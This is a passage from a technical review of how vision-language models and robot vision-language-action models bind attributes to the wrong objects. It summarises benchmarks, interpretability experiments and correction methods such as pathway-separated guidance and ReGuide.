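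Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that the VLM Qwen2-VL-7B uses an object's position as its marker. When the model has to describe an object, its middle layers first represent where the object is, and later layers then retrieve the colour and shape from that place. To test whether the marker really controls the answer, the researchers showed the model four coloured shapes in a grid and asked for the colour of one of them. They computed the average difference between the keys of patches at two positions,

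*D* = E[*k*<sub>B</sub> − *k*<sub>A</sub>]

then added *D* to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B. This exchanged the position markers but left the stored colours alone. When they did this in the layers that retrieve features, the swap worked 93 to 99 percent of the time, and the model gave the other object's colour. The experiment produces a misassociation on demand, much as exchanging two track numbers would.

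Weak markers also seem to cause naturally occurring errors. In a grid of 16 objects, the model described a missing object correctly 79 percent of the time when the objects had few features in common, but only 59 percent when they shared colours and shapes. The researchers then replaced the position marker in the harder images with an average marker from the easier ones, and accuracy rose to 70 percent. Weak markers therefore account for about half of the lost accuracy in this task. It is unclear why shared features weaken the position marker.

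The position information comes mainly from the vision encoder, according to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). In five models, the researchers swapped the vectors for the left and right squares in an image with vectors from a second image, chosen so that only the position information changed. Swapping only the patches that showed the squares had no reliable effect. When the researchers also swapped the strips of background around the squares, the model named the square on the wrong side. In the kitchen, part of the information about where a cup stands would therefore be in the patches that show the counter.

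Cui and colleagues then strengthened this signal in ordinary photographs. This corrected 40 percent of one small model's errors about which object was left of or above another, and 55 percent of a second model's. Random changes of the same kind corrected only 10 and 13 percent. These were errors about spatial relations, so the method might not help as much with colours.

Distractors can also draw attention away from the target. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find a letter of a given colour among many others. Its attention went mostly to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape. They then trained the model to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering, which resembles the one-at-a-time attention in Treisman's theory. In a counting task, models were trained on images with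 up to 10 objects and tested on images with 11 to 15. Accuracy fell to zero for the model trained to answer directly, while the model that listed the objects still did well.

The paper concludes that this training eliminates binding errors. That is plausible for the synthetic letters and shapes, but in real photographs both models did poorly even with familiar numbers of objects. A model can also miscount because it misses an object, which is not a binding error.

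### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

The *InstaBind-Lite* benchmark of August 2026 measures misbinding directly, by checking whether a wrong answer would be right for another object. Its 524 images contain 529 groups of three to six objects of the same class, such as cars, cups or umbrellas. Each of the 1,773 objects has a recorded colour and a place in the left-to-right order. For people, the colour is that of their upper clothing. The 9,580 questions are of four kinds:

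- 1,773 ask for a colour by position, such as "What color is the leftmost car?"
- 1,773 ask for a position by colour, such as "Where is the red car?"
- 2,488 identify the target through its neighbour, such as "What color is the car to the right of the red car?"
- 3,546 ask for a yes or no, such as "Is the middle car red?"

For each misbinding, the scoring program also records how far the source object is from the target. In a row of red, blue and white cups, for example, a model that calls the leftmost cup blue has taken the colour from the adjacent cup, and one that calls it white has taken it from two places away. The program's classifications matched human judgment on all 200 answers that Xu and colleagues checked from the open models.

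The table gives the results in percent. The cropping test used only the first and third kinds of question, so the table includes a separate full-image column for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Misbinding | Misbinding, objects listed first | Misbinding, full image (cropping test) | Misbinding, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4 | 34.0 | 35.2 | 34.3 | 15.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2 | 19.0 | 15.5 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
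| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3 | 18.6 | 19.8 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7 | 14.0 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 13.7 | 12.8 | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5 | 9.3 | – | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1 | 5.8 | – | 7.2 | 9.0 |

The five open models gave another object's colour or position in 19.84 percent of their answers on average, and the two commercial models in 7.55 percent. The open models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their average falls to 16.3 percent without the oldest of them, LLaVA-1.5. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether open models are worse at binding than commercial ones of the same size.

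The two commercial models are within 1.4 points of each other in accuracy, but Qwen3-VL-Plus misbinds about 60 percent more often, so accuracy alone would hide part of the difference between them. A test for invented objects might miss this difference too. In a separate benchmark, Chodavarapu compared models' accuracy on questions about colours, positions, counts and parts with how often a model reported absent objects in the same 200 images, and found almost no correlation (about −0.05). There were only a few questions per image, so this rules out a moderate link but not a weak one.

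### Cropping the image and listing the objects

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce misbinding. In the first, they cropped the image to the target's box plus a 15 percent margin and asked for the colour of the object shown. LLaVA-1.5's misbinding rate fell by more than half and MiniCPM-V-2.6's by nearly half. LLaVA-OneVision improved by about five points, InternVL3 barely changed, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got slightly worse. Qwen2.5-VL did better with a 50 percent margin, which lowered its misbinding rate to 11.2 percent and raised its accuracy by almost four points.

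Cropping the image around the target removes half the problem, because the model no longer has to find the target. If a robot cropped around the wrong cup, it would get an accurate description of the wrong cup.

In the second method, the model listed all the objects from left to right with their colours, then answered the question. This lowered InternVL3's misbinding rate by 4.4 points and MiniCPM-V-2.6's by 3.5, and both became slightly more accurate. LLaVA-OneVision got slightly worse, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 54 to 32 percent.

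These results are compatible with those of Haputhanthri and colleagues, who trained their models to list objects and had them write down coordinates, whereas Xu and colleagues only changed the prompt. A list also doesn't help if the model gives an object the wrong colour in it, because the final answer will then repeat the mistake.

Telling a model which image to use may not be enough if the other images remain in its input. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about one image and found that adding five irrelevant images lowered its accuracy by 13.1 points. Naming the right image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of those points. Accuracy recovered completely when the model had picked the right image and the researchers removed the others.

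The study traced much of the interference to the model's middle layers, where information from the irrelevant images reaches the words of the question. Blocking that path corrected 47 percent of the failures but made 5 percent of the correct answers wrong. The distractors were whole images, and the study did not trace wrong answers to particular distractors. The results still suggest why cropping can help a model that already has a clear description of its target.

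### How much the neighbours explain

About 81 percent of the misbindings in *InstaBind-Lite* came from an object next to the target. Xu and colleagues take this as support for local competition between similar objects. But most of the groups are so small that they contain few objects that aren't next to the target, which makes the figure less striking. In a row of three, for example, a wrong answer about the middle object can only come from a neighbour.

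If a model picked one of the other objects in a row of *n* at random, it would pick a neighbour with an average probability of 2/*n*. Averaged over all the objects in the benchmark, this gives

2 × 529 / 1,773 ≈ 0.60

so about 60 percent of misbindings would come from neighbours by chance. The observed share is still clearly higher, and it lies between 77 and 85 percent for every model. Neighbours do supply more wrong answers than chance would predict, but the excess is about 20 points rather than 80.

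Some of that excess may come from the questions, more than a quarter of which name a neighbour of the target. If someone asks for the colour of the car to the right of the red car and the model answers "red", the program records a misbinding from an adjacent object, although the model may have copied the word from the question. Miscounting has a similar effect, since a model that mistakes the third car from the left for the fourth will report a neighbour's colour. That is a real misassociation, but the error is in finding the target, and the model may have bound every colour correctly. Separate figures for each kind of question would help distinguish these causes.

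The program can also count a simple misreading as a misbinding. For example, if a model mistakes a silver car for a white one and another car in the row is white, the program counts a misbinding. The cropping test suggests this is common. With the neighbours mostly cropped out, the models still gave another object's colour in 9 to 16 percent of their answers. A few crops may have included part of an overlapping neighbour, but that seems unlikely to explain so many.

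The evidence for misbinding is weak for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It gave other objects' colours more often in the cropped images than in the full ones. On the full set of questions, it gave answers that matched nothing in the group more often (9.7 percent) than it misbound (5.8 percent), the reverse of what Treisman and Schmidt found in people. Some of its misbindings are probably genuine, though, since 78 percent came from neighbouring objects. The evidence is much stronger for LLaVA-1.5, which improved sharply when the other objects were removed.

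Chodavarapu asked models to choose an object's colour from three options, first with the photograph and then with a plain grey image. LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 79 percent with the photograph and 40 percent without it, while Idefics2-8B scored 77 and 54 percent. Random guessing would score 33 percent, so the models have evidently learned something about what colour objects usually are. Asking the *InstaBind-Lite* questions with a grey image as a control would show how often such guesses happen to match another object in the row.

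Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark records the order of objects but not the distance between them, so two neighbouring cups may touch or stand half a metre apart. The results can't show whether moving the cups apart would reduce the error, as it does for a tracker. The benchmark also covers only colours, and its error rates may not apply to an object's material, its contents or whether it is clean. Confusing the contents of two cups in the kitchen would be far more dangerous than confusing their colours.

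### Results for stronger models

Newer tests cover stronger models but don't trace wrong answers to other objects in the same way. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on crowded scenes with an average of almost 48 other objects of the target's class. The questions covered colour, pattern, shape, material and other properties, and identified each target with a detailed description, such as the plant whose pot has yellow and white stripes. On real photographs, the best model, GPT-5, answered 52.8 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 89.3 percent for people. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.3 percent.

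Much of the difficulty was in finding the target. Marking it on the image raised accuracy by about 15.5 points on average. Cropping the image raised the average of 13 open models from 39.5 to between 48 and 49 percent, still far below their 76 percent on ordinary benchmarks. More reasoning helped some models, and GPT-5 scored only 32 percent at its lowest reasoning setting. The two Gemini 3 models ran at a low reasoning setting, so their scores of about 46 percent may understate what they can do.

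*Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) comes closer to separating binding from perception. Claude Opus 4.7 counted all the shapes in a scene correctly 96.5 percent of the time and recognized a single cropped shape 95.9 percent of the time. But it correctly counted the shapes of one class, such as parallelograms, in only 72.0 percent of scenes. The paper concludes that most of these errors don't come from missing or misreading individual shapes.

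That conclusion depends on how many shapes a scene contains. If a model misreads each shape 4.1 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will read every shape correctly in only about 72 percent of scenes with eight shapes (0.959⁸ ≈ 0.72). Small recognition errors could then explain the whole gap, without any failure to keep classes and shapes together.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is stronger than any of the models in these tests. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) tested it and five other leading systems on 55 vision benchmarks and found that such systems increasingly succeed when they can organize an image around objects, which is encouraging because binding is a task of that kind. *HumanSightBench* (2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra first or joint first in 14 of 21 basic visual abilities, but behind Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception. Neither finding measures how often the model misbinds attributes.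 GPT-6 Astra can reasonably be expected to do so less often than Gemini 3.5 Flash, but a developer who needs the rate would have to measure it.

### Comparison with tracking

Crowding makes wrong matches more likely in trackers, and similar objects nearby seem to have a comparable effect in VLMs. An engineer can use a tracker's error covariance to estimate how far apart two cups must be for a given error rate, but a VLM provides no such quantity. Developers can often obtain the probability it assigned to the word "blue", but that probability doesn't separate uncertainty about the shade from uncertainty about which cup the question refers to.

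A VLM also has no rule that each patch of an image can be matched to only one object. When asked about two cups in separate questions, it can use the same blue patch for both answers. Joint assignment would prevent this, because a patch assigned to the right-hand cup would no longer be available for the left-hand one. The rule has to apply to parts of the image rather than colours, since both cups might really be blue. However, a one-word answer doesn't reveal which part of the image it came from.

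Asking the model to list every object with its coordinates lets a program check part of the assignment. The program could reject a list that puts two cups in the same place, but it could not detect swapped colours if the positions were right. Joint probabilistic data association would at least show when the two colour arrangements were almost equally likely, whereas a VLM asked for the colour of the left-hand cup may answer "blue" in the same way whether or not another colour was almost as likely.

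## Robots that reach for the wrong object

When a VLM answers "blue" to a question about a cup's color, the answer doesn't show which cup it came from. Robots are easier to check, because a gripper closes on one object and a tester can see which. Such tests have shown that one widely used vision-language-action model (VLA) can locate the named object in the image and still send the arm to a different one, a failure that questions about pictures would miss.

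### How a high success rate can hide the error

Many robot tests don't check whether the robot used the instruction. If a cup is the only object on the counter that the gripper can lift, a robot that ignores the instruction will still bring the cup.

Fang and colleagues measured this effect in LIBERO by running three VLAs with and without instructions. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate fell from 97.1 to 69.1 percent, π<sub>0.5</sub>'s fell from 96.9 to 51.7 percent, and that of an older model, π<sub>0</sub>, fell from 94.2 to 18.5 percent. In the LIBERO-Object task group, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.4 percent with instructions and 98.2 percent without. LIBERO-Goal was the only group in which all three models failed badly, scoring between 3 and 10 percent. Its ten tasks share one scene, so a robot that always did the same task would succeed about 10 percent of the time.

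Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe the cause with conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one thing when another is known. If *T* is the task, ℓ the instruction and *s* the scene, then in LIBERO's training data outside LIBERO-Goal

H(*T* | ℓ) ≈ 0 and H(*T* | *s*) ≈ 0

In the demonstrations, either the instruction or the scene is enough to identify the task. A model can therefore learn the demonstrations well while relying on only one of these cues, and a test that uses the same scenes and instructions won't show which one.

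### Separate scores for reaching and lifting

The InstructMove benchmark of August 2026 closes this loophole by requiring that only one of several feasible goals match the instruction. In its category test, the target stands among five objects of other kinds. In the attribute test, it stands beside two objects of the same kind that differ from it in colour, size, shape or material. The spatial test has two objects of the same kind and a reference object, and only one of the two is in the position described, such as to the left of the reference object. In a fourth test, the robot has to choose both an object and a place to put it.

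For the first three tests, the score is

*S* = 0.5 × Reach + 0.5 × Lift

where Reach is 1 if the gripper comes within a set distance of the right object, and Lift is 1 if it raises that object. Zhao and colleagues trained four models further on 100 simulated demonstrations per task and tested each on 100 new simulated episodes. The table gives the percentages for reaching and lifting, and for the fourth test also for correct placement. The first row shows how often an arm would reach the target if it approached one candidate at random.

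| | Category | Attribute | Spatial | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17 | 33 | 50 | – |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 34 / 4 | 44 / 5 | 36 / 2 | 64 / 7 / 3 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 82 / 57 | 81 / 62 | 46 / 15 | 88 / 48 / 36 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 76 / 17 | 76 / 7 | 50 / 1 | 60 / 6 / 5 |
| Motus | 41 / 10 | 69 / 17 | 51 / 2 | 57 / 2 / 1 |

In the attribute test, GR00T N1.7 and π<sub>0</sub> lifted the right object at about the same low rate, so a benchmark that counted only lifts would rate them as similar. But GR00T N1.7 reached the right object in 76 percent of episodes, compared with 44 percent for π<sub>0</sub>. This suggests that GR00T N1.7 mainly needs better grasping, while π<sub>0</sub> also needs better object selection.

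The spatial results are the most worrying for the kitchen robot, because its instruction to bring the cup left of the kettle is spatial. Three models reached the right object about half the time, as they would if they chose at random. π<sub>0</sub> did worse, perhaps because it sometimes reached neither object. The comparison with chance is rough, since a gripper may pass close to one object on its way to the other, but the results give no evidence that the models used phrases such as "left of" or "behind" to choose.

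In the category test, π<sub>0.5</sub> reached the target in 81 percent of episodes when the kind of object was absent from the training demonstrations and in 82 percent when the kind was familiar, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain its errors.

Zhao and colleagues examined the 18 episodes in which π<sub>0.5</sub> failed to reach a target of a familiar kind. In most of them the arm lifted a distractor, so the grasp itself worked. Fifteen of the lifted distractors resembled the target in colour, shape or use. For example, the robot went to a yellow lotion bottle when the instruction specified a yellow lemon. This looks like an error of attribute binding, in which the model uses "yellow" without tying it to "lemon". However, the researchers don't report how many of the distractors the robot left alone also resembled the target. Many of them probably did, since a match in colour, shape or use was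 enough to count.

The researchers also kept 100 scenes fixed and changed only the instruction. When the instruction named a different object in the scene, π<sub>0.5</sub> reached that object in 72 percent of episodes, compared with 74 percent for the original targets. The instruction therefore influences which object it reaches, but has much less influence on whether it reaches one at all. π<sub>0.5</sub> reached some object in every episode when it had no instruction, and in 99 percent of episodes when the instruction named an absent object.

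### New instructions in familiar scenes

In their LIBERO-CF benchmark of February 2026, Fang and colleagues gave VLAs new instructions in familiar scenes. Some of these instructions involve objects that were only background during training. The benchmark records whether the gripper touches the object in the new instruction and whether it touches the object from the scene's original task. The table gives the average results in percent.

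| Model | Touched the new object | Touched the old object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

All three models completed the old task far more often than the new one. In most trials, π<sub>0.5</sub> would have looked competent to an observer who hadn't heard the instruction.

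The old object seems to draw the arm away from the new one. When the researchers removed the old object from the scenes in the spatial group, π<sub>0.5</sub> touched the new object in 68.5 percent of trials, up from 39.3, and completed the task in 54.4 percent, up from 24.4. Having one fewer object to choose from would also help a robot that guesses, but the arm was clearly able to do many of the tasks it had failed.

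An average also hides large differences between scenes. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran π<sub>0.5</sub> on LIBERO-CF and reported each task separately. Five tasks in the spatial group asked for a ramekin, and the robot reached it in at most 2 percent of episodes. Five others asked for a cookie box, and the robot reached it in 4, 14, 24, 90 and 100 percent of episodes. A developer who tested only the two scenes with the highest rates would conclude that the robot can identify a cookie box and reliably reach it.

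The same thing happens when a reference object is the only way to tell two objects apart. Several LIBERO scenes contain two identical black bowls, and the instruction might specify the one next to the plate. In LIBERO-PRO, another modified version of LIBERO, π<sub>0.5</sub> reached the right bowl every time when the instruction specified the one next to the cookie box. It succeeded in 46 percent of episodes when the bowl was next to the ramekin, and never when it was next to the plate. The LIBERO-CF results suggest that in the failed episodes the arm probably went to the bowl from the original task, though it may have gone somewhere else.

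### The scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut

A robot arm may return to a familiar spot because of the scene or the wording of the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026) separates these causes with two LIBERO-PRO tests on six VLAs. The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed and counted a "reach" if it closed on the object named in the instruction.

The first test swaps the requested object with another one and leaves the instruction unchanged. Suppose the blue cup always stood by the kettle during training, but now the white cup is there and the blue one is by the sink. A robot that looks for the blue cup will go to the sink, while one that relies on habit will go to the kettle. Going to the kettle doesn't show whether the kitchen or the words "blue cup" triggered the habit.

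The second test leaves the scene unchanged but asks for a different object in it. The researchers chose scenes where this object is not in its usual training position. The arm can go to the location of the scene's original task, to the requested object's usual training position, or to the object itself. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the gripper first closed at each place.

| Model | Swap: training place | Swap: requested object | New request: original task's place | New request: training place | New request: requested object |
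|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π<sub>0</sub>-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly take what Zhang and colleagues call the scene shortcut, going where the scene's original task would take them regardless of the instruction. The three π models take the instruction shortcut. A new instruction changes where their arms go, but it sends them to where the requested object was in training.

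The scene shortcut is pure habit, whereas the instruction shortcut is a misassociation because the model applies the correct name to whatever object is now in the old place. The crew of the Vincennes made a similar error when they used a track number that had since been reassigned to another plane.

In the swap test, five of the six models never reached the moved object, so counting only reaches would rate them equally. But two different shortcuts caused their failures. Rewording the instruction might redirect π<sub>0</sub>, though only to another familiar place, and would probably have no effect on OpenVLA-OFT.

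### Finding the object without reaching for it

One explanation for the instruction shortcut is that the model can no longer find the moved object in the image. Robot training can weaken the visual abilities that a VLA inherits from its VLM. To test this explanation, the researchers measured the attention from the words for the object to the image patches that showed it.

In π<sub>0.5</sub>, the attention followed the object. Averaged over nine moved objects, the patches showing the object received 6.4 times as much attention from its name as an average patch. When the instruction named another object instead, the same patches received only 1.3 times the average. In the four other models measured, the attention from the object's own name stayed between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. The π models already differed before they were trained on LIBERO, so the LIBERO demonstrations didn't cause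 the difference.

Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of π<sub>0.5</sub> and watched what the arm did, because attention alone doesn't show that the model uses the object's location to move the arm. An instruction can influence the planned movement by two routes. In what they call the grounding pathway, the image patches take in information from the instruction, and the part of the model that plans the movement reads those patches. The word "butter" can then highlight the patches that show butter. In the direct pathway, the planning part reads the instruction without going through the image.

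They blocked each pathway by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the picture or the instruction. If the model located the object but did not use the location, blocking the grounding pathway would not change how often the arm reached the object. If the direct pathway worked against the grounding pathway, blocking the direct pathway would make the arm reach the object more often. The results below come from 200 episodes of the swap test for each condition.

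| Blocked pathway | Reached the requested object | Closed at its training place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 |
| Both | 4 | 86 |

The count of 29 corresponds to a lower rate than the 21 percent in the previous table because it excludes two tasks. In those tasks, the swap put the requested object where another object had stood in training, so the arm could have reached it just by repeating a movement from training. With those tasks included, blocking the direct pathway raised the number of reaches from 43 to 104.

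Blocking a pathway probably didn't simply damage the model, because the arm still usually reached the object in the original scenes. It did so in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked, and in 213 of 250 in a separate run with the grounding pathway blocked. Either pathway is usually enough when the object is in its usual place, because both direct the arm there. They conflict only when the object has moved, so a test in familiar scenes can't detect the problem.

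π<sub>0.5</sub> has information about where the moved object is, and that information already affects the arm, but the direct pathway usually outweighs it. Its failure is therefore not mainly one of perception. The older π<sub>0</sub> behaves much the same in the swap test, but for a different reason. Its attention doesn't follow the moved object, and blocking either pathway produced no reaches at all. Repairing π<sub>0</sub> would first require training it to locate the object, while a repair for π<sub>0.5</sub> can use the location information it already has.

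The direct pathway seems to turn an object's name into a remembered place. In a further experiment, the researchers gave the image patches the real instruction, which asked for orange juice, but gave the planning part an instruction for a second object. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper closed at the second object's training place, which it never did when the planning part got the real instruction or none. When the image patches got no instruction, the gripper went there in all 50 episodes.

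The two pathways don't separate the influences completely. The words that the planning part reads already contain information from the image, and the image can trigger a habit too. Blocking the direct pathway left most of the failures in place, so the shortcut is only part of the problem.

### When two cameras favour different objects

The robot in these simulations has a main camera that views the whole scene and another on its wrist. In π<sub>0.5</sub>, the object's name still directs attention to the right patches of the main camera's image even when the object is far from the gripper. But the planning part attends less to the object the further away it is, particularly in the wrist camera's image.

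Zhang and colleagues suggest that this makes the original error hard to correct. Once the shortcut has brought the hand to the old place, the wrist camera shows whatever is there up close. The model can use that view to line up a good grasp on the wrong object, even though the main camera's image still points to the right one. In the kitchen, the main camera's image would support reaching for the blue cup by the sink, while the wrist camera's would support grasping the white cup by the kettle.

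A tracker that combined two sensors could use a gate to avoid merging measurements from places that far apart. Attention has no such gate, so a VLA can combine information about the blue cup from one camera with information about the white cup from the other. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation. It fits the attention they measured, but they didn't test it by moving or removing the wrist camera.

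### Retrieving a whole movement

Chen and colleagues proposed a related account in September 2026. They argue that an instruction retrieves a whole familiar movement, which the model then adjusts using the camera. They contrast two ways of choosing an action *a*:

π<sub>ground</sub>(*a* | *s*, ℓ) = π(*a* | *g*(*s*, *r*(ℓ)))

π<sub>lookup</sub>(*a* | *s*, ℓ) = π(*a* | *k*(ℓ))

In the first, *r*(ℓ) is the object that the instruction refers to, and *g* finds it in the scene. In the second, *k*(ℓ) is the most similar instruction from training, and the model repeats the movement paired with it. If each training instruction is always paired with nearly the same movement, both methods fit the demonstrations equally well. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because they never show that one instruction can require different movements.

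The researchers changed scenes and instructions in 381 trials with π<sub>0.5</sub> and labelled what the robot did. In 69 percent of the trials, it followed a movement from training, either for the original task or for another one. It at least roughly met the changed requirement in 27 percent, and its behaviour was incoherent in 4 percent. GR00T N1.7 followed a familiar movement in 73 percent of the same trials. A second person labelled 117 of the π<sub>0.5</sub> trials and mostly agreed about which movements were familiar.

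In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them slightly. Every time, the arm adjusted to the shift but went to the wrong object, the one now in the familiar place. The robots were therefore tracking the object they had wrongly chosen, not simply replaying fixed coordinates.

To test whether the retrieved task controls the arm, the researchers replaced π<sub>0.5</sub>'s internal record of the scene and instruction with the record from another task. The arm ended up closer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of 200 trials without the replacement. It never completed the other task, which is not surprising, since the replacement also prevented the model from using the current camera images.

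Both papers conclude that these models respond to language, that the words often retrieve something from training, and that the camera then guides the details. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* holds that the model retrieves a place, while the September paper holds that it retrieves a movement. The first paper's main measurement can't distinguish the two, because it records only where the gripper closes, and a familiar movement ends in a familiar place. For many purposes the difference is small. The masking experiments also show that in π<sub>0.5</sub> a correct signal competes with the retrieved one, so fixing the error might not require new training.

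### Strengthening the right signal

Fang and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by exaggerating the effect of the instruction. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, computes one movement with the instruction and one without it, then uses

*a* = *a*<sub>without</sub> + ω(*a*<sub>with</sub> − *a*<sub>without</sub>)

With ω = 1 the model behaves as before, and with ω = 1.5 the instruction has 1.5 times its usual effect. On LIBERO-CF, this raised the share of trials in which π<sub>0.5</sub> touched the new object from 30.8 to 40.5 percent. Using a separately trained model to generate the movement without instructions raised it to 46.3 percent.

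This approach assumes that the instruction directs the arm toward the right object. When the instruction shortcut is strong, exaggerating the whole instruction can make the error worse. Zhang and colleagues swapped the alphabet soup with the butter and asked for the soup, and the guidance lowered the number of reaches for the soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the time the gripper closed on the butter, which was where the soup had been.

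Their own method, pathway-separated guidance, strengthens the grounding pathway and removes the direct one. π<sub>0.5</sub> plans a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in small steps, and at each step it predicts a change *v*. The method computes *v* normally and then again with each pathway blocked. Subtracting each blocked version from the normal one gives the grounding pathway's contribution, *v*<sub>g</sub>, and the direct pathway's contribution, *v*<sub>d</sub>. The robot then uses

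*v*′ = *v* + 5*v*<sub>g</sub> − *v*<sub>d</sub>

The arm reached the requested object in 52.6 percent of 500 simulated swap episodes, up from 22.0 percent, and completed the task in 40.8 percent, up from 16.6 percent. It reached the object in 153 episodes where it had failed to before, and still reached it in every episode where it already had. The researchers had tuned the weights on some of these episodes. On episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting position with those used for tuning, the arm reached the requested object 42.5 percent of the time, up from 18.2 percent.

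The method needs no new training and no outside information about where the object is, but it can only strengthen a signal that already exists. It did nothing for the swap test's barbecue sauce, whose name didn't draw attention to the right bottle, and almost nothing for π<sub>0</sub>. It also works poorly when the object has moved far. In another simulated test, it raised the number of reaches from 16 to 67 of 143 when the object had moved 20 to 30 centimetres, but only from 0 to 17 of 246 beyond 30 centimetres. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 percent, and each planning step took about 50 percent longer.

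Retraining can address the cause more directly. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes, and trained the model on each such pair together. This raised the average success rate of π<sub>0.5</sub> in LIBERO-PRO's swap test from 36 to 59 percent. The scenes in each pair have to look different to the model. In an early version for LIBERO-Object, they mirrored the scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. The success rate on the original tasks then fell from 94 to 24 percent, because the model had to learn different movements for scenes it could hardly tell apart.

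### Moving the hand to the right object first

ReGuide, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, introduced, leaves the VLA unchanged and supervises it from outside. It separates success *S* into two parts:

P(*S*) = P(*B*) × P(*S* | *B*)

where *B* means that the arm arrives at the right object in a position from which it can start the task. The first factor is about choosing the object and the second about handling it, like the reaching and lifting scores in InstructMove.

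A separate detector first locates the object named in the instruction. ReGuide then predicts where the robot's hand is going by adding up the movements that the VLA has planned but not yet made. If the hand is heading for another object, ReGuide moves it to a position from which, in the training demonstrations, the hand approached objects shaped like the named one. ReGuide then hands control back to the VLA to grasp the object.

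The researchers tested ReGuide on 16 simulated tasks that combined familiar parts in new ways or introduced a new object. The success rate of π<sub>0.5</sub> rose from 39.0 to 94.5 percent. Much of the gain came from putting the hand in the right area. A crude version that moved the hand to 25 centimetres above the right object, and later above the destination, reached 68.5 percent. The VLA's own skill still mattered. Success fell to 38.1 percent when the researchers replaced its actions after the first handover with a fixed routine that lowered the hand and closed the gripper. In familiar tasks, ReGuide rarely interfered with the choice of object, correcting a supposedly wrong choice in only 3 of 1,500 episodes across three models.

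The 94.5 percent success rate depends on exact object positions from the simulator. With a camera and a detector, success was 87.5 percent, and confusion between objects was one source of error. A matching step processes the detector's output. It resembles joint assignment in tracking and uses gates on height and footprint, which can separate a cup from a bottle but not two cups of the same size.

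ReGuide therefore shifts the risk of misassociation from the VLA to the detector. If the detector confuses the two cups, ReGuide will send the hand to the white one, even if the VLA was already moving it toward the blue one. ReGuide also locates the objects only once, when the instruction arrives, so it could be wrong if somebody then slides the cups along the counter. And it needs the objects' dimensions in advance, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen wouldn't have.

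### Tests with real robots

Most of the results above come from simulations, and Zhao and colleagues caution that they haven't shown whether a model's score on InstructMove predicts its performance on a real robot. Several of the papers also include laboratory tests with real robot arms. The second row of this table compares two ways of training on the same number of demonstrations. The tests in the other rows all used π<sub>0.5</sub>.

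| Test | Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested object among at least five similar ones | Reach | 19 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 2,000 simulated demonstrations added to 200 real ones |
| Objects in positions absent from training | Success | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 | Paired training by Chen and colleagues |
| New combinations and unseen objects | Success | 15 of 100 | 90 of 100 | ReGuide |

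ReGuide's rise from 15 to 90 percent is the best supported of these results, because the researchers tested the VLA with and without ReGuide on the same layouts. ReGuide succeeded in 75 trials where the unaided VLA failed, and the reverse never happened. On tasks from training, success rose only from 43 to 46 of 50, so the large gain comes from the unfamiliar combinations.

Fang and colleagues tested a setup much like the kitchen example, using three identical white cups. They trained π<sub>0.5</sub> on 20 demonstrations with one cup and only one demonstration with each of the others. The robot touched the correct cup in 2 of 10 trials when asked for the left one and in 3 of 10 when asked for the right one. These are too few trials to estimate the rates precisely, but they show that the error occurs on a physical robot, even when the correct and incorrect cups require the same kind of grasp.

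The researchers designed all these tests to provoke mistakes, by moving objects, placing similar ones together or training mostly on one task. The results don't show how often a household or warehouse robot will pick up the wrong object. That rate depends on how often objects change places and how many of them look alike. A robot's own records could understate it, because they may count a firm grip on the wrong object as a success. To count these errors in ordinary use, an operator would have to compare the object in the gripper with the one the user asked for.

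## Computer-use agents that act on the wrong element or record

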